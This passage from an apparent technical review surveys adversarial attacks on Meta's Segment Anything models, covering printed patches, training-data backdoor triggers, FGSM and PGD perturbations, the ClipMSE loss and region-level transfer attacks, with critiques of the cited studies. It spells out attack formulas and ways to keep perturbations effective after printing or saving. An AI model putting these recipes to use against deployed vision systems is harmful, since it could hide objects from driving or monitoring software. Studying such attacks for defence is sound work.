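A patch can also change the predicted mask through the mask decoder. The weights $w$ that turn image features into logits come from a vector that has attended to the entire image. If the patch distorts that vector, every logit changes, even where the image features are intact.

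Both routes exist, but Zhang, Qiao and colleagues didn't measure attention weights, so it is a hypothesis that the patches used them. A simple test would be to take the embedding of a patched image, restore the clean features everywhere except under the patch, and run the decoder. If the mask were still wrong, the damage would be coming through the decoder.

Work on ordinary semantic segmentation shows that such long-range effects are possible. Krishna Kanth Nakka and Mathieu Salzmann (2020) changed a small region of a street scene and altered the labels of objects that didn't overlap with it. The networks they attacked combine information from across the image to improve their accuracy, which allowed the change to affect objects outside that region.

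Shrestha and colleagues measured how far the effect extends on SegFormer-B0, a small transformer that assigns fixed classes. In 24 frames viewed from almost directly overhead, they counted the vehicle pixels that the model lost under the decal and away from it. A "free pixels" decal could have any colours and detail, while the printable decals had to stay within the limits of a printer and a camera.

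| Decal | Vehicles lost | Vehicle pixels lost beneath the decal | Vehicle pixels lost away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, printable | 42% | 25.2% | 3.0% |
| Universal, free pixels | 58% | 34.1% | 6.5% |
| Made for one frame, printable | 100% | 48.0% | 26.2% |
| Made for one frame, free pixels | 100% | 48.4% | 47.0% |

With free pixels, a decal made for a single frame removed almost as large a share of the vehicle's pixels outside its own area as beneath it. The printable version removed a little over half as large a share outside its area as beneath it. When one decal had to work on every vehicle, it had almost no effect outside its own area. The requirement to work on every vehicle seems to limit the decal's reach. Overfitting to the training vehicles wasn't the main reason, since a universal decal with free pixels removed only 3.3% of the distant pixels even on its training images.

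This makes the SAM result more surprising, because the SAM patches were universal too. Several differences might explain it. The SAM patches stayed at a fixed place in the image and didn't have to work from changing viewpoints. They were also larger than the aerial decal, which covers only about 0.14% of a frame at the height Shrestha and colleagues designed it for. SegFormer had been trained specifically to find these vehicles, whereas SAM had only a click to indicate what to outline.

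Shrestha and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, which estimates which parts of an image support a prediction, to check whether the decal was attracting the model's attention. Between 0 and 6% of the evidence for "vehicle" lay within the decal, and the evidence beneath it had weakened without moving elsewhere. This suggests that the patch doesn't hijack attention, at least for universal decals on SegFormer. But Grad-CAM doesn't measure attention weights directly, so the result can't rule out either route in SAM.

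### From pixels to print

Zhang, Qiao and colleagues say they examine SAM from a "physical" perspective, but they pasted all their patches into image files and printed none. They also report no training with rotated, rescaled or differently lit copies. To work, a printed version would have to appear at the size, angle and place used in training, with nearly the same colours.

*AdvScene* (2026), a study of how to evaluate printed patches, lists what a physical patch has to survive: printing, the camera, changes of viewpoint, distance and lighting, and sensor noise. The usual remedy is Expectation over Transformation. At every step of the optimization, the attacker applies a random transformation $t$ to the patch $p$ before placing it in an image, and looks for the patch that works best on average:

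$$p^* = \arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t}\big[\,L\big(x \text{ with } t(p)\big)\,\big]$$

When optimising a patch, attackers often penalise colours that a printer can't reproduce and fine detail that a camera would blur. These penalties make the patch more reliable once it is printed and photographed, but leave fewer patterns to choose from.

Federico Nesti and colleagues (2022) tested an adversarial patch for driving scenes first in digital images, then in a driving simulator, and finally on a printed billboard outdoors. The attacks were notably less effective in the real world, and the group questioned how much such attacks matter for automated driving.

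In the aerial study, Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the printed colours were about 46% less saturated than the ones requested. Restricting the decal to colours the printer could produce didn't always weaken it. The restricted decal did better than one made with an idealized palette on three of six fixed-class segmentation models, but worse on CLIPSeg. The full set of constraints weakened the decal far more. For a decal 1.2 metres wide, requiring a limited palette, little fine detail and a resemblance to an ordinary cargo marking cut the success rate on SegFormer-B0 from 4.2% to 0.1%.

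They then stuck printed decals on die-cast model vehicles and photographed each vehicle with and without one. The decals caused no failures, but the test was small and shows only that their true success rate is probably below 13.3%. The simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the result is consistent with the decals having no effect or working as well as predicted.

Printed patches also worked in *IAP* (2025), which optimizes them to be hard to see. They succeeded 70% of the time on average across five kinds of object, with five photographs of each. The target was apparently a classifier, so the attack only had to change one label. There is no comparable physical result for SAM.

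### SAM 2 and SAM 3

No optimized patch attack on SAM 2 or SAM 3 appears to have been published as of October 2026. *Distractors are the Real Enemy* (2026), which attacks video tracking based on SAM 2, reviews the earlier attacks on SAM and SAM 2 and describes none of them as a patch. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) uses a universal perturbation against SAM 2. Zhou and colleagues and *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (2026) both attack SAM 3, but neither presents the method as a patch attack.

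The lack of attacks on the newer models is not evidence that they resist patches. If a patch in the corner of an image lowered SAM 3's presence score, it could suppress every instance of a named object without covering any of them. A patch that appears briefly in a video might leave errors in SAM 2's memory after it disappears. Both are guesses based on the models' architectures. The near-zero scores from 2023 apply only to the original SAM.

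### Triggers planted during training

A backdoor trigger can look just like an adversarial patch but works differently. An attacker optimizes an adversarial patch against a trained model to exploit weaknesses the model already has. To plant a backdoor, an attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns to fail whenever a certain mark appears. The mark can be a plain circle, which would not be expected to affect a model trained on clean data.

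*Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) develops BadSeg, a backdoor attack on semantic segmentation, and adapts it to SAM. The attacker first trains a substitute model on similar data and uses it to choose the trigger's shape, size, position, number and opacity from a list of options. They then stamp the trigger on some of the training images and change the correct masks to match the desired failure. A model trained on this data should behave normally unless the trigger appears in an image.

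They tested three failures on the smallest SAM 2 model, using a dataset of 2,187 images of chemistry experiments. The trigger distorted the mask in 91.3% of cases, erased it in 90.8% and produced a mask where there was no object in 91.7%. These success rates are all they report for SAM 2. They don't define success for masks without class labels, or say how accurate the poisoned model was on clean images. They also didn't test the trigger on an unpoisoned SAM 2, the obvious control.

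Zhang, Tian and colleagues' more detailed experiments on ordinary segmentation models show how much the attack's success depends on the training data. In an attack that makes cars disappear into the road, triggers shaped like a circle, a square, a triangle and a Batman logo each succeeded on 92 to 95% of the car pixels. The same attack succeeded on only 1.4% of the pixels of trains, which they attribute to the small number of trains in the dataset. The success rate for cars was 88% when 5% of the training images contained the trigger, and 94% when 20% did.

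Moving the trigger from the centre of the car to a random place outside it also reduced the success rate, from 94% to 70%. The attack was slightly less successful on ViT-B, a transformer with attention across the whole image, than on Swin-T, which applies attention within windows (92% against 95%). Zhang, Tian and colleagues suggest that global attention may dilute the signal of a small trigger, contrary to the idea that it helps a small patch spread its influence. They didn't test this explanation, and a difference of two or three percentage points is weak evidence for it.

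Someone who runs Meta's original weights is exposed to adversarial patches, but to a backdoor only if an attacker poisoned Meta's training data. The backdoor risk is greater for a company that retrains SAM 2 on images from the internet or downloads a version retrained by a stranger. Retraining on clean data helps only partly. In the car experiment, ten rounds of training on a clean 10% subset lowered the backdoor's success rate from 94% to 53%, and methods for detecting images with a trigger did little better than chance.

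Zhang, Tian and colleagues describe how an attacker could print the trigger and stick it on the back of a parked car, but they did not test this. Evidence for physical triggers on SAM 2 is therefore as limited as evidence for printed patches on SAM.

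## Imperceptible perturbations aimed at one image and one prompt

In the simplest attack with an imperceptible perturbation, the attacker has SAM's weights and one photograph, and knows exactly where the user will click. Few real attackers know this much, so the results show how much damage a perturbation of a given size can do under favourable conditions, but little about how often such attacks would work in practice.

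### FGSM and PGD

Let $L(x)$ be a loss that rises as the mask gets worse, and let $g$ be its gradient, which has one entry for every colour value in the image. For a small change $\delta$, the loss is approximately linear:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_k g_k\,\delta_k$$

If no $\delta_k$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in size, each term of the sum is largest when $\delta_k$ has the same sign as $g_k$ and uses the whole budget. This gives the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues presented in 2015:

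$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(g)$$

Changes too faint to see can add up because the attacker alters about 3.1 million values at once. If changing any one value by one level shifts a pixel's logit by only a millionth, then moving every value by eight levels, each in the harmful direction, would shift that logit by about 25 under a linear estimate. That is enough to take the pixel from well inside the mask to deep in the background. If the directions were random, most of the shifts would cancel, and the total would typically be about 0.014.

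The linear estimate gets worse as the image moves away from the original. Projected Gradient Descent (PGD), which Aleksander Madry and colleagues presented in 2018, therefore takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t))\big)$$

The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ enforces the budget. For example, with a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2, a colour value of 120 reaches 128 after four upward steps. A fifth would make it 130, so the projection sets it back to 128. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step lowers the value to 126. FGSM can't make such corrections because it uses only the gradient at the original image. To minimize a loss, as in the next example, the attacker changes the plus sign before the step to a minus.

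### A loss that removes the mask

To remove a mask in *ATTACK-SAM*, Zhang and colleagues wanted a loss that would push hardest on the highest logits and take them well past zero, so that the result wouldn't depend on small fluctuations. The squared distance from a negative target does both. They set the target to −10, a typical background logit:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{i,j} (y_{ij} + 10)^2$$

This loss has a flaw. A pixel at −15 is exactly where the attacker wants it, but it is also 5 away from the target, so minimizing the loss pulls it back up. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by treating every logit below −10 as if it were −10. They call the result ClipMSE:

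$$L_{\text{ClipMSE}} = \sum_{i,j} \big(\max(y_{ij}, -10) + 10\big)^2$$

The table shows both losses worked out for four pixels. Minimizing the loss lowers the logit where the gradient is positive and raises it where the gradient is negative.

| Logit | Plain squared error | Gradient | ClipMSE | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 324 | 36 | 324 | 36 |
| 2 | 144 | 24 | 144 | 24 |
| −4 | 36 | 12 | 36 | 12 |
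| −15 | 25 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the last pixel to −10 would still leave it in the background, but it would weaken the attack indirectly. A single perturbation has to change all the logits at once, so any part of it used to raise deep background pixels cannot be used to lower the object's pixels. ClipMSE still pushes down the pixel at −4, which is already outside the mask, to give the attacker a safety margin.

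Zhang and colleagues tested both losses with randomly chosen clicks and a budget of 8/255, using one step of 8/255 for FGSM and ten steps of 2/255 for PGD. With ClipMSE, FGSM lowered the mIoU from 1.0 to 0.481 and PGD lowered it to 0.049. With plain squared error, PGD lowered it only to 0.164. Clipping made almost no difference to FGSM, which reached 0.487 without it. They explain that a single step rarely takes a logit below −10, so there is little to clip. They don't state in the main text how many images these averages cover, but the gap between 0.164 and 0.049 is large, and ClipMSE was designed to produce it.

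The same study found that the perturbation removed less of SAM's mask when the prompt was a different click from the one the attacker used. It also found that a perturbation made on an image classifier removed only some of SAM's masks.

### Masks that the attacker chooses

The same approach can enlarge a mask. Zhang and colleagues replaced −10 with a positive target $P$ and clipped the logits above it, so that pixels already well inside the mask no longer count:

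$$L_{\text{enlarge}} = \sum_{i,j} \big(\min(y_{ij}, P) - P\big)^2$$

In their example, a click at a random point then returned the entire image as one mask. To produce a chosen shape $T$, an attacker has to raise the logits inside it and lower those outside. One can do this by adding the two losses, each over its own pixels:

$$L_T = \sum_{(i,j)\in T} \big(\min(y_{ij}, P) - P\big)^2 + \sum_{(i,j)\notin T} \big(\max(y_{ij}, -10) + 10\big)^2$$

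This combination only illustrates the principle, since Zhang and colleagues give their own formulas for chosen masks in an appendix. They first shifted an object's mask to a new place and flipped it horizontally and vertically, in each case trying both adding a copy and replacing the original. Moving a mask was harder than copying it because the attack also had to erase the original.

They then made SAM return masks that did not match the shape of the clicked object. A click on a dog returned a circle or a square at a random position. In another example, they targeted the mask of a person's legs from a different click on the same photograph, and the click on the dog returned a mask that included the legs but also part of the dog. They also made SAM draw the outline of a cow from a second photograph on the picture of the dog, and the dog's outline on the picture of the cow.

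All of these results are individual examples without success rates. They show that a perturbation can steer SAM's mask quite precisely, but not how often an attacker would succeed on a random photograph. Zhang and colleagues mention small stray fragments where they wanted no mask. Even so, a chosen mask could be more troublesome than an empty one, because a program can easily reject an empty mask, while a connected, animal-shaped mask of normal size would pass simple checks.

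### How small a budget is enough?

Zhang, Qiao and colleagues used the same clipped loss, also with a target of −10, and varied the budget from 0.1/255 to 8/255. They compared FGSM with 20 steps of PGD. The table gives the mIoU for ViT-H, SAM's largest encoder, measured against SAM's own mask of the clean image.

| Budget (× 1/255) | Click: FGSM | Click: PGD | Box: FGSM | Box: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
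| 0.1 | 0.793 | 0.802 | 0.634 | 0.598 |
| 0.3 | 0.673 | 0.514 | 0.439 | 0.261 |
| 0.5 | 0.577 | 0.312 | 0.364 | 0.123 |
| 0.8 | 0.528 | 0.177 | 0.317 | 0.057 |
| 1 | 0.521 | 0.172 | 0.298 | 0.036 |
| 3 | 0.477 | 0.033 | 0.279 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.454 | 0.016 | 0.282 | 0.006 |
| 8 | 0.460 | 0.017 | 0.276 | 0.011 |

PGD does most of its damage before the budget reaches a single intensity level. Random noise has to be far stronger to matter: as noted earlier, Gaussian noise at the highest of five strengths left ViT-H at 0.731. (In that test SAM segmented everything in the image without a user's prompt, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.)

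Raising FGSM's budget tenfold, from 0.8/255 to 8/255, lowers the score with clicks only from 0.528 to 0.460. We would expect this if the gradient at the original image is a poor predictor of the loss several intensity levels away. At 0.1/255, where the linear estimate should be most accurate, FGSM with clicks was slightly more effective than PGD on all three encoder sizes. An evaluation that used only FGSM at 8/255 would therefore make SAM look much more robust than it is.

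A larger encoder doesn't protect SAM either. With click prompts and a perturbation budget of 0.5/255, PGD reduced mIoU to 0.312 for ViT-H, 0.335 for ViT-L and 0.333 for ViT-B. At 8/255, mIoU fell below 0.02 for all three.

At 8/255, these figures are close to those in *ATTACK-SAM*: 0.460 against 0.481 for FGSM, and 0.017 against 0.049 for PGD, which ran for twice as many steps in the later study. The agreement gives some support to the method, but the two papers share four authors, so it isn't an independent replication.

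Boxes score lower than clicks at every budget and with both attacks, which is surprising because a box gives SAM more information about the object. Zhang, Qiao and colleagues don't discuss the difference, but one possible reason is that SAM returns three candidate masks for a click. If they scored the candidate closest to the reference, as they appear to have done in the occlusion test, the attack had to spoil all three. The difference may not hold for newer models. Zhou and colleagues found boxes harder to attack than clicks or text on SAM 3, although they used one perturbation for many images.

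The precision scores for boxes are also ambiguous. Under PGD, precision falls from 0.90 at 0.1/255 to 0.19 at 3/255, while recall falls from 0.61 to 0.005. The drop in precision could mean that the few remaining mask pixels lie mostly outside the object, or that many masks were empty and the program recorded their undefined precision as zero.

### What survives in an image file

An ordinary 8-bit image file stores colour values as whole numbers, so if an attacker changes a value from 120 to 120.3, saving the file rounds it back to 120. Rounding removes every change smaller than half a level, so an image attacked at 0.1/255 or 0.3/255 becomes identical to the original when saved. SAM would then return its original mask, and the mIoU would be 1.

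Zhang, Qiao and colleagues measured 0.802 and 0.514 at these budgets, so they must have given SAM the unrounded values. Their results are a valid measure of the model's sensitivity, but they don't apply to a file that someone could upload to a website.

At a budget of exactly 0.5/255, the outcome depends on the rounding rule. If the software rounds halves up, a pixel value of 120 becomes 121 when raised to 120.5 but returns to 120 when lowered to 119.5, so increases become full levels and decreases vanish. If it rounds halves to the nearest even number, 120 stays the same in both cases, but an odd value such as 121 changes by a full level in either direction. Rounding also alters a perturbation with a budget of 0.8/255, because a change of 0.8 becomes a change of 1.

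The smallest meaningful budget for an 8-bit file is therefore 1/255, at which PGD still lowered the mIoU to 0.172 with clicks and 0.036 with boxes. The attack may be slightly weaker once the image is saved, because PGD can change values by fractions of a level, and rounding would alter those changes. FGSM avoids this problem at 1/255 because it moves every value by exactly one level. An attacker can also avoid it by rounding during the optimization and keeping only the changes that survive.

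Formats with finer levels are an exception. In a 16-bit image, a change of 0.1/255 is about 26 levels, so it would survive saving. It would reach the model only if the software didn't convert the image to 8 bits first.

### Huang's test on more images and with a different loss

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Segment Anything*, tested ViT-H on a much larger sample of 11,186 images from SA-1B and 200 street scenes from KITTI, a dataset for self-driving cars. For each image, they chose an annotated mask at random and clicked on a random point inside it. They then used the oracle score described earlier, counting whichever of SAM's candidate masks best fit the annotation.

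Huang and colleagues' main metric, mIoU, averages the object's IoU with the background's. On SA-1B, PGD at 8/255 lowers it from 0.955 to 0.607. This average makes the attacks look milder than they are, because the background is so large that its IoU stays at 0.98 even when most of the object is missing from the mask. The table therefore gives only the object's IoU.

| Budget | SA-1B: FGSM | SA-1B: PGD | KITTI: FGSM | KITTI: PGD |
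|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.911 | 0.911 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| 0.5/255 | 0.753 | 0.709 | 0.512 | 0.489 |
| 1/255 | 0.706 | 0.660 | 0.483 | 0.431 |
| 2/255 | 0.673 | 0.419 | 0.457 | 0.291 |
| 4/255 | 0.656 | 0.278 | 0.441 | 0.207 |
| 8/255 | 0.651 | 0.235 | 0.444 | 0.191 |

The attack must do more than change which mask SAM ranks first, because even the best candidate averages only 0.235 at 8/255 on SA-1B. In most cases, none of the candidates outlines the object well any more.

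SAM seems much more robust here than in Zhang, Qiao and colleagues' test, especially at small budgets. At 1/255, its score under PGD is 0.660 here and 0.172 in their test. The best-candidate scoring and the outside reference may explain part of the gap, but the step size probably matters too. Huang and colleagues used ten steps of 1/255 at every budget. When the budget is only 0.5/255, a step is as wide as the whole permitted range, so a value at one end can only stay there or jump to the other end. At 1/255, a value that starts from the original can only be one level down, unchanged or one level up. PGD therefore has few values to search at either budget. The scores under PGD drop most sharply between 1/255 and 2/255, where the budget first exceeds the step. This study therefore does not establish that SAM withstands changes of one level.

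The choice of loss also matters. Huang and colleagues mainly used the combination of losses Meta trained SAM with, under which any error in the mask helps the attacker. PGD made the mask of a train window spill over the window's edges, and it left many parts of a building out of the mask. With the mean squared error from *ATTACK-SAM* on the KITTI images, PGD was weaker at 1/255 (0.489 instead of 0.431) but stronger at 8/255 (0.106 instead of 0.191).

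They also tried two other multi-step attacks. BIM, a close relative of PGD, gave nearly the same results. SegPGD, an attack designed for segmentation models, was less effective on SA-1B at 8/255, leaving an IoU of 0.347 compared with 0.235 for PGD. Apparently, a method that works well on models with fixed classes is not always the best choice for SAM.

PGD reduced segmentation accuracy more for small objects than for large ones. Huang and colleagues split the masks in each KITTI image into a larger and a smaller half. At 8/255, the attack lowered the IoU of the larger objects from 0.599 to 0.228 (38% of the original score) and that of the smaller ones from 0.561 to 0.136 (24%). This is a concern for driving systems because small objects in a street scene include distant cars and bicycles.

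### Inverting the mask of a person

In *Red-Teaming Segment Anything Model*, Jankowski, Sobieski and colleagues (2024) chose 100 photographs of single people from SAM's training data. Because SAM had no working text input, they gave the word "person" to a separate detector, GroundingDINO, and used the box it returned as SAM's prompt. They kept this box fixed during the attack, so the perturbation could affect only SAM.

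Their target $Y$ was the inverse of the correct mask, with the background selected and the person left out. They repeatedly moved every colour value by one level:

$$x \leftarrow x - \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \|\sigma(y) - Y\|^2\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts each logit $y$ into a probability between 0 and 1. For a pixel that should become background, the ClipMSE gradient is 36 at a logit of 8 and 24 at a logit of 2, so it is larger where SAM's confidence is higher. With $\sigma$, the gradients are about 0.0007 and 0.18. The attack therefore acts mainly on low-confidence pixels at first and may need many steps to reverse the high-confidence ones.

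Jankowski and colleagues call their attack a modified FGSM, but it takes repeated steps, which makes it closer to PGD. They mention no fixed limit on the size of the changes. The largest change to any colour value in an image averaged 11.6 levels, somewhat above the usual limit of 8, and the root mean square change was about 3.6 levels. They describe the changes as invisible, based on example images.

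The attack lowered the IoU with the original mask to 1.4%. On the same images, the IoU was 5.7% with the prompt "human" and 3.3% with "man", either of which could lead the detector to draw a slightly different box. The standard deviation for "human" was 19.6 percentage points, far larger than the mean, so the attack probably failed on a few images and succeeded almost completely on the rest. For instance, if 8 of the 100 images kept an IoU of about 73% and the others fell to zero, the mean and standard deviation would be close to the reported ones.

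These numbers don't show that the masks were inverted, because an empty mask has an IoU of zero with the original, just as a perfectly inverted one does. Measuring inversion would require comparing the attacked mask with the target $Y$. Jankowski and colleagues show a few masks that spell out text, which proves that the method can reach a specific target. They ran this test only on a small scale because the masks took many iterations.

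They also developed a sparser attack, the Focused Iterative Gradient Attack (FIGA), which at each step changes only the 2,653 values with the largest gradients, by five levels each. It lowered the IoU to 1.7% for "person" and had a smaller mean squared change than the other attack (7 against 13). But the largest change to a value averaged 254 levels, almost the entire range. FIGA's perturbations are therefore not imperceptible in the usual sense, which requires a limit on the change to every pixel. They resemble a patch broken into scattered dots, even if these are hard to notice in a large photograph.

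FIGA was also more fragile than the perturbation spread over all pixels. With the prompts "human" and "man", the IoU rose to 19%, and adding a little random noise to the attacked images restored the masks. The perturbation spread over all pixels still worked on average when Jankowski and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 3.6 levels, as large as the perturbation itself. Only much stronger noise restored the masks. Based on the linear estimate, this may be because random noise mostly cancels out across millions of values and so leaves the perturbation's coordinated effect largely intact, but they didn't test this explanation.

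### What is known about SAM 2 and SAM 3

Later work has concentrated on universal perturbations. *Vanish into Thin Air* attacks SAM 2 with a universal perturbation, which it distinguishes from "sample-wise" attacks that fit the perturbation to one input. Zhou and colleagues and *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* also use universal perturbations, in white-box attacks on SAM 3. Zhou and colleagues include *ATTACK-SAM* in their comparison, but they adapted it to produce a single perturbation for many images, so its result there is weak evidence of how the original method would perform on SAM 3 with one image and one prompt.

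Universal results do set a limit on how robust a model can be to single-image attacks. Anyone who can use one perturbation $\delta$ on all images can also use it on a particular image, or replace it with a better one for that image. At the same budget, the best tailored perturbations $\delta_x$ therefore leave at most as much overlap on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_{\delta_x} \text{IoU}(x+\delta_x)\Big] \;\le\; \min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{IoU}(x+\delta)\big]$$

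Zhou and colleagues' universal perturbation reduced SAM 3's average mIoU on still images to 2.49% with a budget of 10/255. An attacker who optimized separately for each image and prompt could do at least as well under the same conditions, because they could start PGD from the universal perturbation and keep the best result. It follows, without a direct test, that SAM 3 is not robust to single-image attacks at 10/255.

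The inequality doesn't imply that a model is safe from image-specific perturbations when a universal attack fails. In *Universal Concept Disruption*, a universal perturbation with a budget of 4/255 lowered SAM 3's mask AP, a detection score from 0 to 100, only from 59.43 to 56.73. A perturbation made for one photograph could be far more effective at the same budget, because it doesn't have to work on any other. Zhou and colleagues report a considerable drop at that budget with a different universal attack.

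With text prompts, SAM 3 might be easier to attack than the original SAM because its final detection score is the product of a match score and a presence score. Suppose the software keeps detections with a final score above 0.5, and one query has a match score of 0.9. The detection disappears once the presence score falls below 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, a logit of 0.22. Removing a SAM mask of 10,000 pixels means pushing 10,000 logits below zero, although neighbouring logits tend to move together. It is uncertain whether the presence score is that easy to lower, since a universal perturbation that targeted only this score did little damage in *Universal Concept Disruption*. Running PGD on single images, once against the presence score and once against the full set of detection scores, would test this directly.

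SAM 2 has no stored frames to use when it segments a still image, so an attacker can apply FGSM or PGD to its encoder and decoder much as on SAM. Zhou and colleagues cite the work on SAM 2 as evidence that its memory weakens attacks on videos, so a single-frame result shouldn't be taken as the success rate on a whole video.

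## Attacks that work when the prompt is unknown

An attacker who alters a photograph to defeat one click usually can't control where the user will click. In *ATTACK-SAM*, Zhang and colleagues used a perturbation of 8/255 to erase the mask SAM produced for one click, then clicked elsewhere on the same image. SAM's mIoU was 0.423 at the new points and 0.049 at the attacked points.

Attack-SAM suggests that the perturbation concentrates around the click, where SAM draws the mask, and has less effect on other regions. Its ClipMSE loss makes this likely because it largely ignores logits that are already very low. Suppose the attacker clicks on a dog that stands next to a cow and tries to erase the dog's mask. The cow counts as background for that click, so its logits are already low, and damaging its features would barely reduce the loss.

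Two prompts can also respond differently to the same damage. The weights $w$ that turn image features into logits depend on the prompt $p$. If the perturbation shifts the features at one position by $\Delta e$ and the weights stay the same, the logit there changes by

$$\Delta y = w(p) \cdot \Delta e$$

If features had only two numbers, a shift of $(-9, 0)$ would lower the logit by 18 for a prompt with weights $(2, 0)$ but leave it unchanged for a prompt with weights $(0, 2)$. A perturbation also changes the weights, but this simplified example shows why erasing an object's mask for one prompt doesn't erase it for every other prompt.

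### Optimizing over many clicks

The obvious remedy is to attack many clicks at once and hope that the user's click resembles one of them. With $K$ source points $p_1, \dots, p_K$, the attacker looks for

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_{\text{ClipMSE}}(x+\delta,\, p_k)$$

When Zhang and colleagues used 100 source points, the mIoU at an unseen point fell to 0.125, and with 400 it fell to 0.097. Most of the gain comes from the first hundred points. Even with 400, the mIoU was about twice as high as in an attack on a known point.

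The encoder processes the image only once per step, however many prompts are used, and decoding 400 prompts adds less computation than four encoder passes.

In *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation*, Lu, Yang and Wang (2024) got a much weaker result from the same method. They attacked SAM's smallest encoder, ViT-B, on 1,000 images from SA-1B, also with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and many source points (they give 400 as an example). They prompted SAM for each of the 98,875 annotated masks in these images, using randomly placed points and boxes of varying size. The mIoU was still 0.681, and only 24% of the masks fell below an IoU of 0.5.

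The gap is probably due in part to how much weight each test gives small objects. In a photograph with 98 small objects and a sky that fills half the frame, a random click lands on the sky half the time, but the sky counts for only one case in 99 in an average over annotated masks. If Zhang and colleagues chose their test points at random, as they appear to have done, their score of 0.097 mostly describes large regions and is a poor guide to how well the attack hides a particular small object. The box prompts and the use of annotations as the reference may also contribute to the gap.

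### Attacking every click within a region

An attacker who wants to hide one object doesn't need to defeat clicks across the whole picture. Shen, Li and Wang (2024), in *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models*, let the attacker draw a rectangle $R$ around the object and try to make SAM fail wherever the user clicks inside it:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \text{uniform}(R)}\big[L_{\text{ClipMSE}}(x+\delta,\, p)\big]$$

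The attack approximates the average with an evenly spaced grid of points, which avoids the gaps that random sampling can leave. In the example image, clicking anywhere on a corgi no longer selects it, but SAM still segments objects outside the rectangle.

They tested 200 images from SA-1B, each with a region one third of the image's width and height. The test click was a random point in the region, and the reference was SAM's mask on the clean image. As a baseline, they attacked only the centre of the region. The table gives the mIoU for perturbations made on ViT-B. The ViT-H columns give the results for the same perturbed images on SAM's largest encoder, which the attack had not used.

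| Budget | ViT-B: centre | ViT-B: grid | ViT-H: centre | ViT-H: grid | ViT-H: grid with spectrum transform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.206 | 0.030 | 0.596 | 0.463 | 0.450 |
| 4/255 | 0.105 | 0.018 | 0.485 | 0.433 | 0.177 |
| 8/255 | 0.043 | 0.015 | 0.440 | 0.408 | 0.093 |
| 16/255 | 0.037 | 0.013 | 0.325 | 0.316 | 0.114 |

On ViT-B, attacking a single point at the centre with a budget of 8/255 lowers mIoU to 0.043, about as low as for a known click in *ATTACK-SAM*. The centre and the test click probably often lie on the same object, so a perturbation for one also works for the other. The grid makes a large difference only at small budgets.

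The grid does little for ViT-H, so Shen and colleagues added a spectrum transform, which varies the image's frequencies during the optimization. High frequencies correspond to edges and fine texture, and low ones to smooth areas. They reasoned that different models rely on different frequencies, so a perturbation that survives many random changes to them should carry over better. Each step of the attack works as follows:

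1. Add Gaussian noise $\eta$ to the image and convert it into frequencies with the discrete cosine transform (DCT).
2. Multiply each frequency by its own random factor between $1-\rho$ and $1+\rho$, and convert the result back into an image.
3. Add the current perturbation and compute the gradient of the grid loss.
4. Repeat this for several random copies, average the resulting steps, and use the average to update the perturbation.
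5. Clip the attacked image so that no value exceeds the budget.

The first two operations together are

$$ST(x) = \text{DCT}^{-1}\big(\text{DCT}(x+\eta) \odot M(\rho)\big)$$

where $M(\rho)$ holds the random factors. (The published pseudocode adds the gradient step to the perturbation. That would raise the loss, so an attacker who wants to remove the mask has to subtract it.)

The improvement on ViT-H is large, but changing the frequencies may not be the main cause. At 4/255, the mIoU was 0.177 with $\rho = 0.1$ and 0.193 with $\rho = 0.01$, both far below the plain grid's 0.433. Since $\rho = 0.01$ changes no frequency by more than 1%, the Gaussian noise or the averaging over several copies probably accounts for most of the gain. Shen and colleagues don't report a run with noise and averaging but no frequency changes, which would settle the question.

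Grid spacing has a moderate effect. In a 400×400 pixel region, the mIoU was 0.090 with points 50 pixels apart (64 points) and 0.127 with points 80 pixels apart (25 points).

Shen and colleagues also tried their perturbations from ViT-B, with the spectrum transform, on other versions of SAM:

| Target model | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| HQ-SAM (B) | 0.516 | 0.026 |
| HQ-SAM (L) | 0.693 | 0.226 |
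| HQ-SAM (H) | 0.710 | 0.295 |
| EfficientSAM (Ti) | 0.081 | 0.078 |
| EfficientSAM (S) | 0.118 | 0.116 |
| FastSAM (S) | 0.401 | 0.257 |
| FastSAM (X) | 0.675 | 0.554 |
| MobileSAM | 0.729 | 0.570 |

HQ-SAM keeps SAM's trained encoder and adds small components to sharpen the mask. The result for HQ-SAM (B) is therefore hardly black-box, since the attacker optimized the perturbation on the same encoder.

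The EfficientSAM scores are also suspicious because they are already very low at 2/255 and barely change when the budget quadruples, although the same small perturbation left ViT-H at 0.450. Something other than the attack may have kept them low, such as a reference mask from a different model. A score on clean images would show whether it did, but the results don't include one.

Shen and colleagues uploaded a few hand-picked images, perturbed within a budget of 8/255, to Meta's online SAM demo. Only some clicks in the target region returned a wrong mask. They suspect that the service preprocesses images or has countermeasures, but incomplete transfer from ViT-B to whichever model the demo runs could also explain the failures. The test shows that an attack on a deployed service is possible, but does not measure how often one succeeds.

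### Distorting the features that every prompt shares

An attacker can also leave out the prompt altogether and attack SAM's encoder. Croce and Hein (2023), in *Segment (Almost) Nothing*, push the embedding $\phi(x)$ as far as possible from that of the clean image:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\|_2^2$$

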